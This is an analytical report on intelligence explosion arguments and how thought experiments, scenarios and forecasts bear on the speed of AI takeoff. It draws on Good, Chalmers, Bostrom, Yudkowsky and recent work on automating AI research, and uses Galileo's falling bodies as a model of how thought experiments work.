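# Intelligence explosion scenarios and thought experiments: what they can show about the speed of AI takeoff

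## What an intelligence explosion is and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI so effectively that capability rises faster and faster for a substantial period. In this feedback loop, AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research or do it better. The idea is narrower than the "technological singularity". Yudkowsky (2013) complains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that this phrase often means no more than a general speed-up of the economy.

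For decades, intelligence explosions were discussed mostly by philosophers and futurists. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes self-improving AI as now an active research priority. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, which is one reason for the change. If an intelligence explosion did begin, its speed would determine how long people had to react.

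### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

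Everything up to the conclusion is hard to fault, because the definition does nearly all the work: a machine that beats people at every intellectual task beats them at designing machines. The conclusion needs more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that repetition is only implicit in the passage. One machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. Yet a chain of ever-better machines can still go nowhere much. If the first successor is 10 per cent better than its designer, the next 5 per cent better and the next 2.5 per cent, then every machine improves on the one before it, and the whole endless series finishes less than a quarter better than the machine that began it. (The philosopher David Chalmers later wrote the missing step in as an explicit premise.)

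Good also said nothing about time. His argument is consistent with each generation of machines taking an afternoon or a century. It starts with a machine already far beyond human ability, so it doesn't cover the period that now worries people most, when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Later definitions added speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity, and Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less. These additional claims need support that Good did not offer.

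### Terms

People use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to development that runs without humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Ord uses the term much more broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. From here on, this report uses the term in the broad sense of AI contributing to the making of its own successors, because that sense leaves open whether the result is explosive.

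Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it, measured in calendar time. The same sequence of AI systems could appear over ten years or ten weeks.

Compute is the computing power available for training AI systems, running them and testing research ideas. Software efficiency measures how much an algorithm gets out of its training compute. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives software efficiency as an example of an output of AI research and the number of researchers as an example of an input. Much of the recent debate concerns software because it can improve research sooner than hardware can. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, Chan and colleagues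 note, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 3, one year of research yields what would otherwise have taken three. Counting output can easily inflate the multiplier. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, responds that this doesn't amount to eight times the research, since coding is only part of the job, though in every model Kwa tried, a researcher's total output still more than doubled. Even that figure covers only the researchers' own work, and the pace of AI research also depends on how long experiments take.

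### Helping, accelerating and running away

Discussions of intelligence explosions often conflate the claims that AI helps to build AI, that AI progress accelerates, and that AI progress runs away. A technology can help to build its successor without progress running away, as chips have long done by powering better tools for designing chips. Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's general index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change of pace in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method could explain the whole change, even if humans had done all the research behind the method.

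The difference between accelerating and running away matters more for takeoff speed. Suppose software efficiency doubles once a year when humans work alone. At one company, AI tools double the pace of research but never get any better at it, so efficiency doubles every six months. At a rival, the tools are useless at first, but each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take three-quarters as long: twelve months, then nine, then just under seven. After three years, the first company has a 64-fold gain and the rival has not quite a 32-fold gain. The rival catches up about halfway through the fourth year, and the arithmetic then gives an unlimited number of doublings in the six months that remain. No real process would follow the arithmetic that far, but for the first three years, anyone judging by total progress would have picked the wrong company as the one with the explosion.

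Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the distinction a formal test. Hold the number of human researchers and the stock of physical compute fixed, so that any further speed-up has to come from the AI itself. Let $A$ be the level of AI technology and $g$ its growth rate. An explosion occurs if $g$ keeps rising as $A$ rises, at a proportional rate that stays above zero however large $A$ becomes:

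$$\liminf_{A \to \infty} \frac{d \ln g}{d \ln A} > 0$$

The company with the steady tools fails this test, because its growth rate jumped once and then stayed flat.

Growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite on any date. In Ord's example, a capability grows 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the capability would eventually outgrow every exponential but remain finite. Any real explosion must still end. Chan and colleagues expect physical and computational limits to stop progress from speeding up further progress at some point, though nobody knows how far off those limits are. METR lists several reasons an acceleration might end much sooner, such as shortages of data or of compute for experiments. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and concludes that it cannot rule out a long and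 rapid acceleration.

### The four premises of a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff requires runaway AI progress in a short calendar time. For that to happen, four premises must hold, about automation, returns, bottlenecks and loop time. They correspond closely to what Chan and colleagues call frictions: hard-to-automate tasks, diminishing returns, limited compute and data, and slow processes such as training runs. Good's definition assumes the automation premise and leaves the other three open.

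The automation premise is that AI can do the research that produces better AI. It matters because the resulting workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which language models produce text), and that a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as current models.

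Adding more AI workers does not help, however, with a task that AI cannot do at all. Tadepalli objects that the standard economic model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If AI could do every part of AI research except judge which results to trust, that job would stay with the few hundred people who are good at it. Progress would jump to some multiple of its old pace and then stop accelerating, because more AI assistants would only add to the results waiting for those people to judge.

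How high the multiple could go depends on how much work remains for humans. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour can multiply research capacity by at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do and $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At Tadepalli's value for $\sigma$, 0.61, automating half the tasks allows about a sixfold gain, and automating nine-tenths allows a gain of more than 350-fold. Because the ceiling climbs so steeply, the model can produce an explosion without AI ever taking over the last task, so long as the human share shrinks fast enough. The premise is therefore less demanding than it first looks. It does not require complete automation on some particular day, but it does require automation to keep advancing.

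The returns premise is that each round of improvement adds enough research ability to offset the growing difficulty of the next. Difficulty grows because researchers can't make the same discovery twice. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains already made are removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it trains on. Researchers express the balance between ability and difficulty as a returns parameter, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up by itself when $r$ is above 1, holds steady when it is exactly 1 and slows when it is below 1.

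Suppose AI does all the research, with as many chips as it can use and no delays, but total effort has to triple for every doubling of efficiency. Discoveries surge when AI replaces human researchers, but after that each doubling takes longer than the one before. Yudkowsky calls an extreme version of this the "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers build AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only slightly more than one would because the easy discoveries have already been made.

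The bottleneck premise is that scarce inputs other than research labour, especially compute for experiments, do not hold the process back. It would be false if the only way to tell whether an idea worked were to test it at close to full scale. Millions of excellent AI researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for chips, and progress would roughly keep pace with the opening of new data centres.

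The loop-time premise is that the time between generations of AI, which Ord calls the generation time, becomes short enough for the process to be fast in calendar time. Training runs for the leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that more efficient algorithms could keep shortening both training runs and experiments. Suppose each new model is vastly better than the one that designed it, but training and checking it takes two years and can't be sped up. Capability would then rise in large jumps two years apart. This could still be an intelligence explosion, though a slow one, whereas if any of the other premises fails, there is no runaway progress.

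The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, illustrates how much generation time can matter. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the output doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times faster for the same return per generation. He uses the reactor only as a simple starting example and draws no conclusion from it about AI, but the arithmetic applies there too. A process grows if its return is above 1, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each generation takes.

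### Why the debate has relied on imagined cases

All these worlds are invented, as is much of what people have argued about since 1965. Until recently, no AI system had done any appreciable part of the work of building a better one, so researchers had nothing to measure and could draw comparisons only with other kinds of process (human evolution, economic growth, the steady improvement of computer chips). Yudkowsky quotes a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg that found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He responded partly by describing three imagined worlds with low, middling and high returns, while warning that each brought in many assumptions of its own. Even in 2025, the year of the detailed scenario *AI 2027*, Ho and Whitfill attributed the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence. In an imagined case, a writer can at least hold three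 premises fixed and vary the fourth, which nobody could do by observation. Observational evidence has begun to appear. In November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported after an 11-week investigation that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with most of the acceleration due to AI.

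## How to judge a thought experiment, a scenario and a forecast

People imagine the future of AI for several purposes, and an objection that defeats one kind of imagined future can be irrelevant to another. For example, some people worry that a company with unlimited AI researchers would still run short of chips for experiments. In a thought experiment, we might imagine two companies with the same chips, one with a thousand researchers and the other with a million, and consider whether the second would make discoveries a thousand times as fast. A scenario might describe a company that automates its research in March 2028, uses up its computing budget by June and spends the autumn trying to buy a power station. An economist would write an equation relating discoveries to researchers and chips. A forecaster might give a 30 per cent probability that the pace of AI progress triples by the end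 of 2029.

The thought experiment tests one claim, that discoveries keep up with the number of researchers. It doesn't matter that no such companies exist. A critic should look for a flaw in the reasoning, or an unnoticed detail of the set-up that produces the verdict. The scenario is meant to show that events could happen in this order and for these reasons, so a critic should look for an impossible step, or for people who act against their own interests. Anyone can check the equation's algebra. The serious objections are about whether discoveries depend on researchers and chips in that way, and where the numbers came from. Of the four, only the forecast gives the likelihood of any outcome.

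A scenario can therefore be useful even if it is improbable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Detailed scenarios have many more than ten steps, but the author may still have noticed something important about one of them.

A forecast, by contrast, needs a probability, because "takeoff could be fast" is consistent with any outcome. A common way to score that probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of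 seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30 per cent. If AI solves one by then, the first group will score 0.04 and the second 0.49; if it doesn't, they will score 0.66 and 0.09. Even if AI does solve one, the second group might still be the better forecasters, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen often. It would take dozens of such questions to find out.

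Nobody has a record of that kind for takeoff. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, point out that no forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have been resolved. They define AGI roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They also doubt that skill on short, well-specified questions carries over to an unprecedented event. In surveys of AI researchers, different phrasings of the same definition have moved the estimated date by ten to 15 years.

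### What scenario planners want from a scenario

Scenario planners have mostly not judged their work by its accuracy. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, worked through ways a nuclear war could begin and continue so that officials would think about decisions they preferred to avoid. He saw scenarios as a way to draw attention to causes and to the points where somebody has to choose.

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell, applied the idea to business. Before the 1973 oil shock, his team described a sharp rise in the price of oil. Wack thought a scenario had failed if it didn't change how managers saw their business, and that scenarios that only laid out the obvious uncertainties usually failed. He therefore separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges will cause a flood downstream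 within days, but next year's rain can't be predicted.

The same separation is useful for AI. The supply of chips over the next few months is close to settled, but the returns parameter, $r$, is not settled at all. A scenario that presents both as equally firm numbers makes it hard to see which parts are predictable and which are uncertain.

Sarma and colleagues, in a text drafted largely by language models under the direction of RAND researchers, apply this tradition to AGI. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is sensible advice for a ministry, but it doesn't help much in judging whether takeoff will be fast, because a plausible, disastrous and badly neglected future can still have only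 a 1 per cent chance of happening.

Two of their other recommendations help more. One is to ask conditional questions, because a bare 20 per cent chance tells an official nothing about whether a given policy would change it. The other is to name, in advance, observations that should change people's minds. Their example is that anyone who assumes a long wait for AGI should think again if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. An author who attaches such a marker to a scenario can turn out to be wrong early, while the information is still of use. (*AI 2027* has enough dated events for readers to check it in this way.)

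Predictions can affect what they describe, which makes them harder to judge. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips, and then companies planned around it because they expected their competitors to keep up with it. A scenario about an AI race could likewise come true partly because managers at AI companies read that their rivals would hurry, and hurried too. Its accuracy would then be weaker evidence that the author had understood the technology.

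### Galileo's falling bodies

Thought experiments have a stricter job, and the standard example of one that refutes a claim comes from Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638). It targets Aristotle's view, as Galileo reports it, that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights. Galileo's spokesman Salviati imagines a large stone falling at a speed of eight and a smaller one falling at a speed of four (the dialogue appears in Fowler's extract, *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*). If the stones are tied together, the slower one should hold the faster one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall at more than eight (at twelve, if speed is strictly proportional to weight). The pair can't do both, so the argument refutes the view without a physical experiment.

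Schrenk (2004) writes out the premises in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*. Let $S(w)$ be the natural speed of a body of weight $w$, and let $w_1$ be the weight of the heavier of the two stones. Aristotle's rule gives the first line below, Galileo's remark about tied stones gives the second, and the third just adds the weights.

$$w_1 > w_2 \;\Rightarrow\; S(w_1) > S(w_2)$$

$$S(w_1) > S(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; S(w_1) > S(w_1+w_2) > S(w_2)$$

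$$w_1 + w_2 > w_1$$

The first and third lines together imply that the pair falls faster than the large stone. The first and second imply that it falls more slowly. At least one of the lines must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Galileo rejects the first. Schrenk argues that Aristotle could reject the second instead. If the stones have become one body, that body has its own natural speed of twelve, and there is no longer a slow stone to hold it back. If they are still two bodies, no single body has their combined weight.

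This escape requires a rule for when two things become one, and such rules look strange. The philosopher Simon Blackburn imagines a heavy dumbbell whose connecting rod gets thinner and thinner until somebody snips it, and asks whether the last snip could dramatically change the speed of the two ends. Schrenk agrees that this is very hard to believe, but replies that our disbelief comes from experience of how things fall.

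Schrenk also applies the same pattern of argument to ice cream. Suppose a bigger portion is better than a smaller one. Adding the small portion to the big one then gives a result that is better than the big one alone, because there is more ice cream, but also worse, because the small portion lowers the average. The argument concludes that all portions are equally good. This is absurd, and the faulty step is obviously the averaging. Galileo's argument also relies on averaging, but there it is much more believable.

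Even a complete refutation of Aristotle would leave open the possibility that light bodies fall faster than heavy ones, or that different bodies follow different rules. Schrenk notes that reaching Galileo's own law would require repeating the argument in the opposite direction and then assuming that all bodies follow the same rule. Galileo limited the conclusion to bodies of the same density. He also didn't rely on the tied stones alone, since another character in the dialogue reports that a cannon ball and a musket ball, dropped from 200 cubits, land less than a hand's span apart. Nor can thinking about tied stones show how far a stone falls in one second.

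### Where the knowledge comes from

Galileo's readers could learn about stones just by thinking, which is odd. Norton's *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* gives the least mysterious explanation, that thought experiments are disguised arguments. Their premises come from experience, though the reader often supplies them without noticing. The conclusion is exactly as good as the argument would be without the picturesque details. Norton has reconstructed many famous cases from physics as arguments and knows of none that can't be reconstructed this way.

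Norton argues that any rival explanation should account for pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite verdicts, by explaining how one of them goes wrong. In one pair, about a helicopter rotor, lift is proportional to $(Rv)^2$ on Norton's assumptions, where $R$ is the radius and $v$ the speed of the air. Doubling the rotor's radius and halving its speed therefore leaves the lift unchanged, and repeating this forever gives an infinitely large rotor that stands still and keeps the helicopter in the air. The other thought experiment starts with a rotor at rest, which lifts nothing, and doubles its size forever. This also gives an infinitely large rotor that stands still, but it lifts nothing. The lift depends on how quickly $v$ shrinks as $R$ grows, which the description "an infinite rotor at rest" leaves unspecified.

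Arguments for an intelligence explosion also repeat a step indefinitely, so they deserve some of the same suspicion. The imagined company whose doublings took less and less time doubled without limit only because the arithmetic applied one rule forever, and the first few doublings are no evidence that such a rule will last.

James Robert Brown thinks that a few thought experiments go beyond argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes his reading of Galileo, in which the collapse of Aristotle's rule makes it obvious that everything falls at the same speed, although nobody has collected new data, derived the result from old data or found a truth of logic. Brown thinks this is a kind of perception of the laws of nature, and that it is fallible, like eyesight. Norton objects that people quickly learn when their eyes are unreliable, for instance in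 dim light, but have no comparable way to catch a mistaken perception of a law. This is a strong objection, because if two people "just see" opposite things about takeoff, Brown's account gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held that people learn about their own concepts from thought experiments. Aristotelians had treated average speed and speed at an instant as one concept, and some of Galileo's other cases forced them to separate the two. Comparing the two imagined AI companies likewise forces readers to separate fast progress from runaway progress.

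Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, goes further and argues that reasoning about particular imagined objects can justify conclusions that a plain argument from the same information could not. A reader who pictures the two stones may notice how odd it would be for a piece of string to determine their speed. Norton replies that ordinary arguments can overturn concepts too. Bertrand Russell did this by asking whether the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves is a member of itself. Either answer leads to a contradiction, so not every property defines a set.

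According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular view of how thought experiments work is that people build a mental model of the situation and run it, using the story as instructions. This view owes something to the physicist Ernst Mach, who thought that people draw on "instinctive knowledge" from past experience. One of Mach's favourite examples was a chain draped over a frictionless double slope. People can see that the chain won't slide by imagining its two ends joined with more chain underneath to make a loop. If the loop started to slide, it would never stop, and everyone knows that things don't behave like that.

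People have lifelong experience of hanging and sliding objects, but no experience of a laboratory with 20 million AI researchers. Someone who tries to picture one will probably borrow from human organisations, where new staff need training and meetings multiply. Norton would say this person lacks true premises and Mach would say they lack experience, but either way they can't tell which of those features would carry over to the AI laboratory.

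### Missing backgrounds and loose knobs

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes complained in 1988 that thought experiments leave out too much background. Wilkes was criticizing a well-known case of Derek Parfit's in which people split in two like amoebas. Wilkes argued that readers don't know what they would say about these people's identity until they know, for example, whether the people can predict when they will split, and whether their society has marriage and how it would work. Wilkes also wanted thought experiments to obey the known laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the first point but rejects the second, because physicists can learn a lot by asking whether stars would have formed under a different law of gravity.

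"Imagine that a million copies of the best AI researcher start work tomorrow" has the same gaps as the amoeba case. The verdict depends on what chips the copies run on, whether they need those same chips for experiments, and whether they come up with different ideas or all have the same one. Two readers who fill in these details differently can reach opposite verdicts and believe that they disagree about intelligence explosions, when they are judging different scenarios.

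Daniel Dennett called a thought experiment designed to produce a gut reaction an "intuition pump". In *Intuition Pumps*, he writes that the influential ones in the history of philosophy have been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". Following Douglas Hofstadter, he advises treating an intuition pump as a machine with many knobs, and turning them all to see whether it still produces the same intuition. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as intuition pump*, argue that Dennett wanted people to test and adjust their intuitions, contrary to critics who think he simply dismissed them.

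Dennett did this to Frank Jackson's case of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees a red tomato, most readers feel that she learns something new, and Jackson concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts. In Dennett's version, Mary is given a bright blue banana. She says at once that it's a trick, because she knows that bananas are yellow and knows what seeing yellow would do to her. If that ending is as believable as the first, readers had their feeling about the tomato because they failed to imagine what knowing every physical fact would be like. Readers could easily make the same mistake when they try to imagine "a million brilliant researchers".

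### What an imagined case can do to a premise

At minimum, an imagined case shows that a set of claims is consistent. Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle", in which millions of brilliant AI researchers achieve little because the easy discoveries have already been made, shows that full automation and slow progress can coexist. A coherent story of a fast takeoff shows that full automation and fast progress can coexist too, but neither story shows that its outcome is likely.

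A thought experiment can also refute a universal claim, as Galileo's was meant to. The chain of machines whose gains halve each time refutes the claim that endless improvement must eventually lead far beyond the first machine. Such a counterexample needn't be realistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who uses a thought experiment this way to a defence lawyer, who only has to raise a reasonable doubt. But the method doesn't work against claims about what will *probably* happen, which are the kind that careful people on both sides of the takeoff debate make.

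Exposing a hidden assumption is often more valuable. Tadepalli's example of the first-year students exposed one in the standard economic model of research. Anyone who uses the model after reading it has to take a position on how far numbers can replace talent, though the example doesn't settle that question.

Finally, a case can show which quantity matters most. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the research done each month rises in step with software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before, from a workforce that is twice as productive, and so takes

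$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about four months when $r$ is 1.2 and nearly five years when $r$ is 0.8. Anyone who wants to know how fast takeoff would be should evidently find out about $r$.

But the calculation can't be used to find $r$. Its value depends on how hard the next discoveries in AI are, and the author had to choose a number before the story could start. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem in a much larger model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. They think its main contribution was to make the assumptions behind any takeoff prediction explicit, and to show that the speed of automation largely determines whether the transition is gradual or rapid. The parameters for automation are also highly uncertain, and they dominate the output. If an author puts measured values into an imagined case, the evidence comes from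 the measurements.

### The five checks

These arguments suggest five questions to ask of any imagined case about takeoff.

1. **Which premise does it target?** A case against Aristotle's rule is not yet a case for Galileo's, and a case about automation may have no bearing on returns.
2. **Does it vary one thing at a time?** The rotor misleads because size and speed change together. If an imagined company gets better AI, more chips and a new training method in the same month, nobody can say which of them caused the explosion.
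3. **Does the author state the background conditions?** This is Wilkes's complaint. For AI, the conditions that matter most are usually the supply of compute, the work that humans still do and the time that training takes.
4. **Does the verdict survive changed details?** Dennett's knobs include the names, the dates and the size of the numbers.
5. **Where does the verdict come from?** It may come from logic, from known facts or from a hunch. Norton's method of writing out the premises is the best way to tell.

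The fifth question should count the most, because a case can do well on the other four and still rest on a guess. Scenarios nearly always do badly on the second, because a good story needs more than one thing to change. This limits their value as tests, but it isn't a reason for planners to discard them.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) provides a good case to practise on. It asks readers to imagine that everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this compressed history, people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

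The exercise assumes a tenfold speed-up and examines the claim that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, so it tests none of the four premises of a fast takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse are open about this, and argue separately that such a speed-up is likely.

On the second check, their first version has a problem, which they acknowledge. If every process in history ran ten times faster, people's thoughts would too, and Kennedy would experience the same thirteen days as before. The 20 minutes are alarming only if Kennedy thinks at the normal speed. They offer a second version, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. This version is less dramatic but much better, because it isolates the gap between how fast technology changes and how fast people can respond.

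The background of the compressed century is less detailed. It isn't clear who makes all the discoveries if the scientists are asleep as well. In a real intelligence explosion, AI would make them, and it could also advise the president. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advisers might help significantly, though they expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a constraint. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The compressed century leaves out both the AI advisers and these differences between fields.

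Changing the details weakens the verdict but does not overturn it. At twice the normal pace, the missile crisis would have lasted six and a half days, which is uncomfortably short but much longer than the 31 hours it would have lasted at ten times the pace. Most of the century's inventions also didn't need a quick response. A government that took a year to respond to the contraceptive pill would have risked much less than one that took a day too long to respond to the missiles. The worry is strongest for weapons and crises, and for speed-ups near tenfold.

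The verdict rests partly on known facts. People can't think ten times faster, and Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision within 24 hours would probably have led to a quite different and far riskier course. The rest is a judgement about how well institutions would adapt. None of this is evidence that the tenfold speed will occur.

MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the efficiency of running it improves about tenfold. Together, these would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year. If those trends last until AI does as much research as humans do, total research effort will then grow far faster than it ever has. Whether discoveries would speed up tenfold depends on how much progress each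 extra unit of effort still produces and on how long the experiments take.

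## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

The returns premise concerns how much progress an extra unit of research still produces. Philosophers debated it well before anyone had useful figures for AI. In 2010, David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to AI somewhat beyond any human, which would in turn lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis" to keep this chain from stalling. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

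Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by a fraction $\delta$. Under the thesis, every later machine improves on its designer by the same fraction, so after $n$ generations

$$I_n = (1+\delta)^n I_0$$

where $I_0$ is the intelligence of the first machine. With gains of 10 per cent, the chain passes a thousand times its starting level at the 73rd generation. But the thesis leaves very little room for slippage. If each gain is one-twentieth smaller than the one before, so that 10 per cent gives way to 9.5 and then to about 9, the endless series levels off at about seven times the starting level. That would still be a remarkable machine, but people who predict an explosion usually have in mind a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

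Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggested that their design abilities differed by relatively little, yet Turing produced a computer and the average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this samples a single moment in the earliest days of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still to be made. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing computers. And Turing's machines couldn't design anything themselves, so the example covers only one step in the chain of improvements.

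These objections seem right, though a defender of Chalmers can drop the word "always" and keep most of the argument. If each machine were twice as good as its designer, seven generations would be enough for a hundredfold gain, even if the ratio collapsed afterwards. But the defender would then have to say how long the ratio will hold, and Turing doesn't help answer that.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

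In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two things that Chalmers's ratio runs together. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

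If AI does the designing, optimization power might rise in proportion to the system's intelligence, $I$. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially, which can still be slow. Thorstad points out that at 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years.

To get faster growth, Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, so that each improvement makes the next one easier. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to $I^2$, which takes it to infinity in a finite time. On Bostrom's figures, it doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

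Bostrom based his case for falling recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement) on computer chips. He supposed that capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the pace that Moore's law and better software had produced, while the effort behind it stays constant. The same effort then adds more capacity in each period than in the last, so the effort per unit must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity. If the AI also contributes its own growing effort, growth becomes explosive.

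The algebra is correct, but the effort behind Moore's law wasn't constant. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Chip companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

Bostrom also gave more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as that an AI could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no sign that they would add up to an explosion, since humanity already has the Library of Congress. Developers have since made large gains by training language models on enormous collections of text, so the example is stronger than Thorstad's reply suggests. But they can't get the same gain twice, and a sustained explosion needs a supply of such gains. Bostrom also suggested that a single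 missing insight might separate ordinary software from superintelligence. That is possible, but as Thorstad says, it restates the hope without adding evidence for it.

### Human evolution and the control rod

Yudkowsky used natural selection as an example of a process that kept making improvements without an increase in its resources. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though it should have if better brains had been getting exponentially harder to find.

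Like Bostrom's, the argument is that a process has kept improving minds or machines without getting smarter itself, so the improvements would come faster if it did get smarter. Yudkowsky adds that people have used the gains from farming, science and computing for many things, but never to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalents of these, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much faster than any in human history.

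In an "intelligence fizzle", an effort of $w$ brings a return of only $\log w$. If $w$ is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908 units of improvement (using natural logarithms). Adding those units to the original effort raises the next round's yield to only 6.915, and later rounds hardly change it. Many problems in computer science behave like this because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially.

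Yudkowsky calls the short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", but thinks a longer analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. Like the Turing example, the argument relies on a sample from only one stretch of the curve. The sample is also biased, because only a lineage that got as far as ours could ask the question, and it ends at human intelligence. The argument is therefore decent evidence that there was no barrier just below human ability, but takeoff concerns progress above that level.

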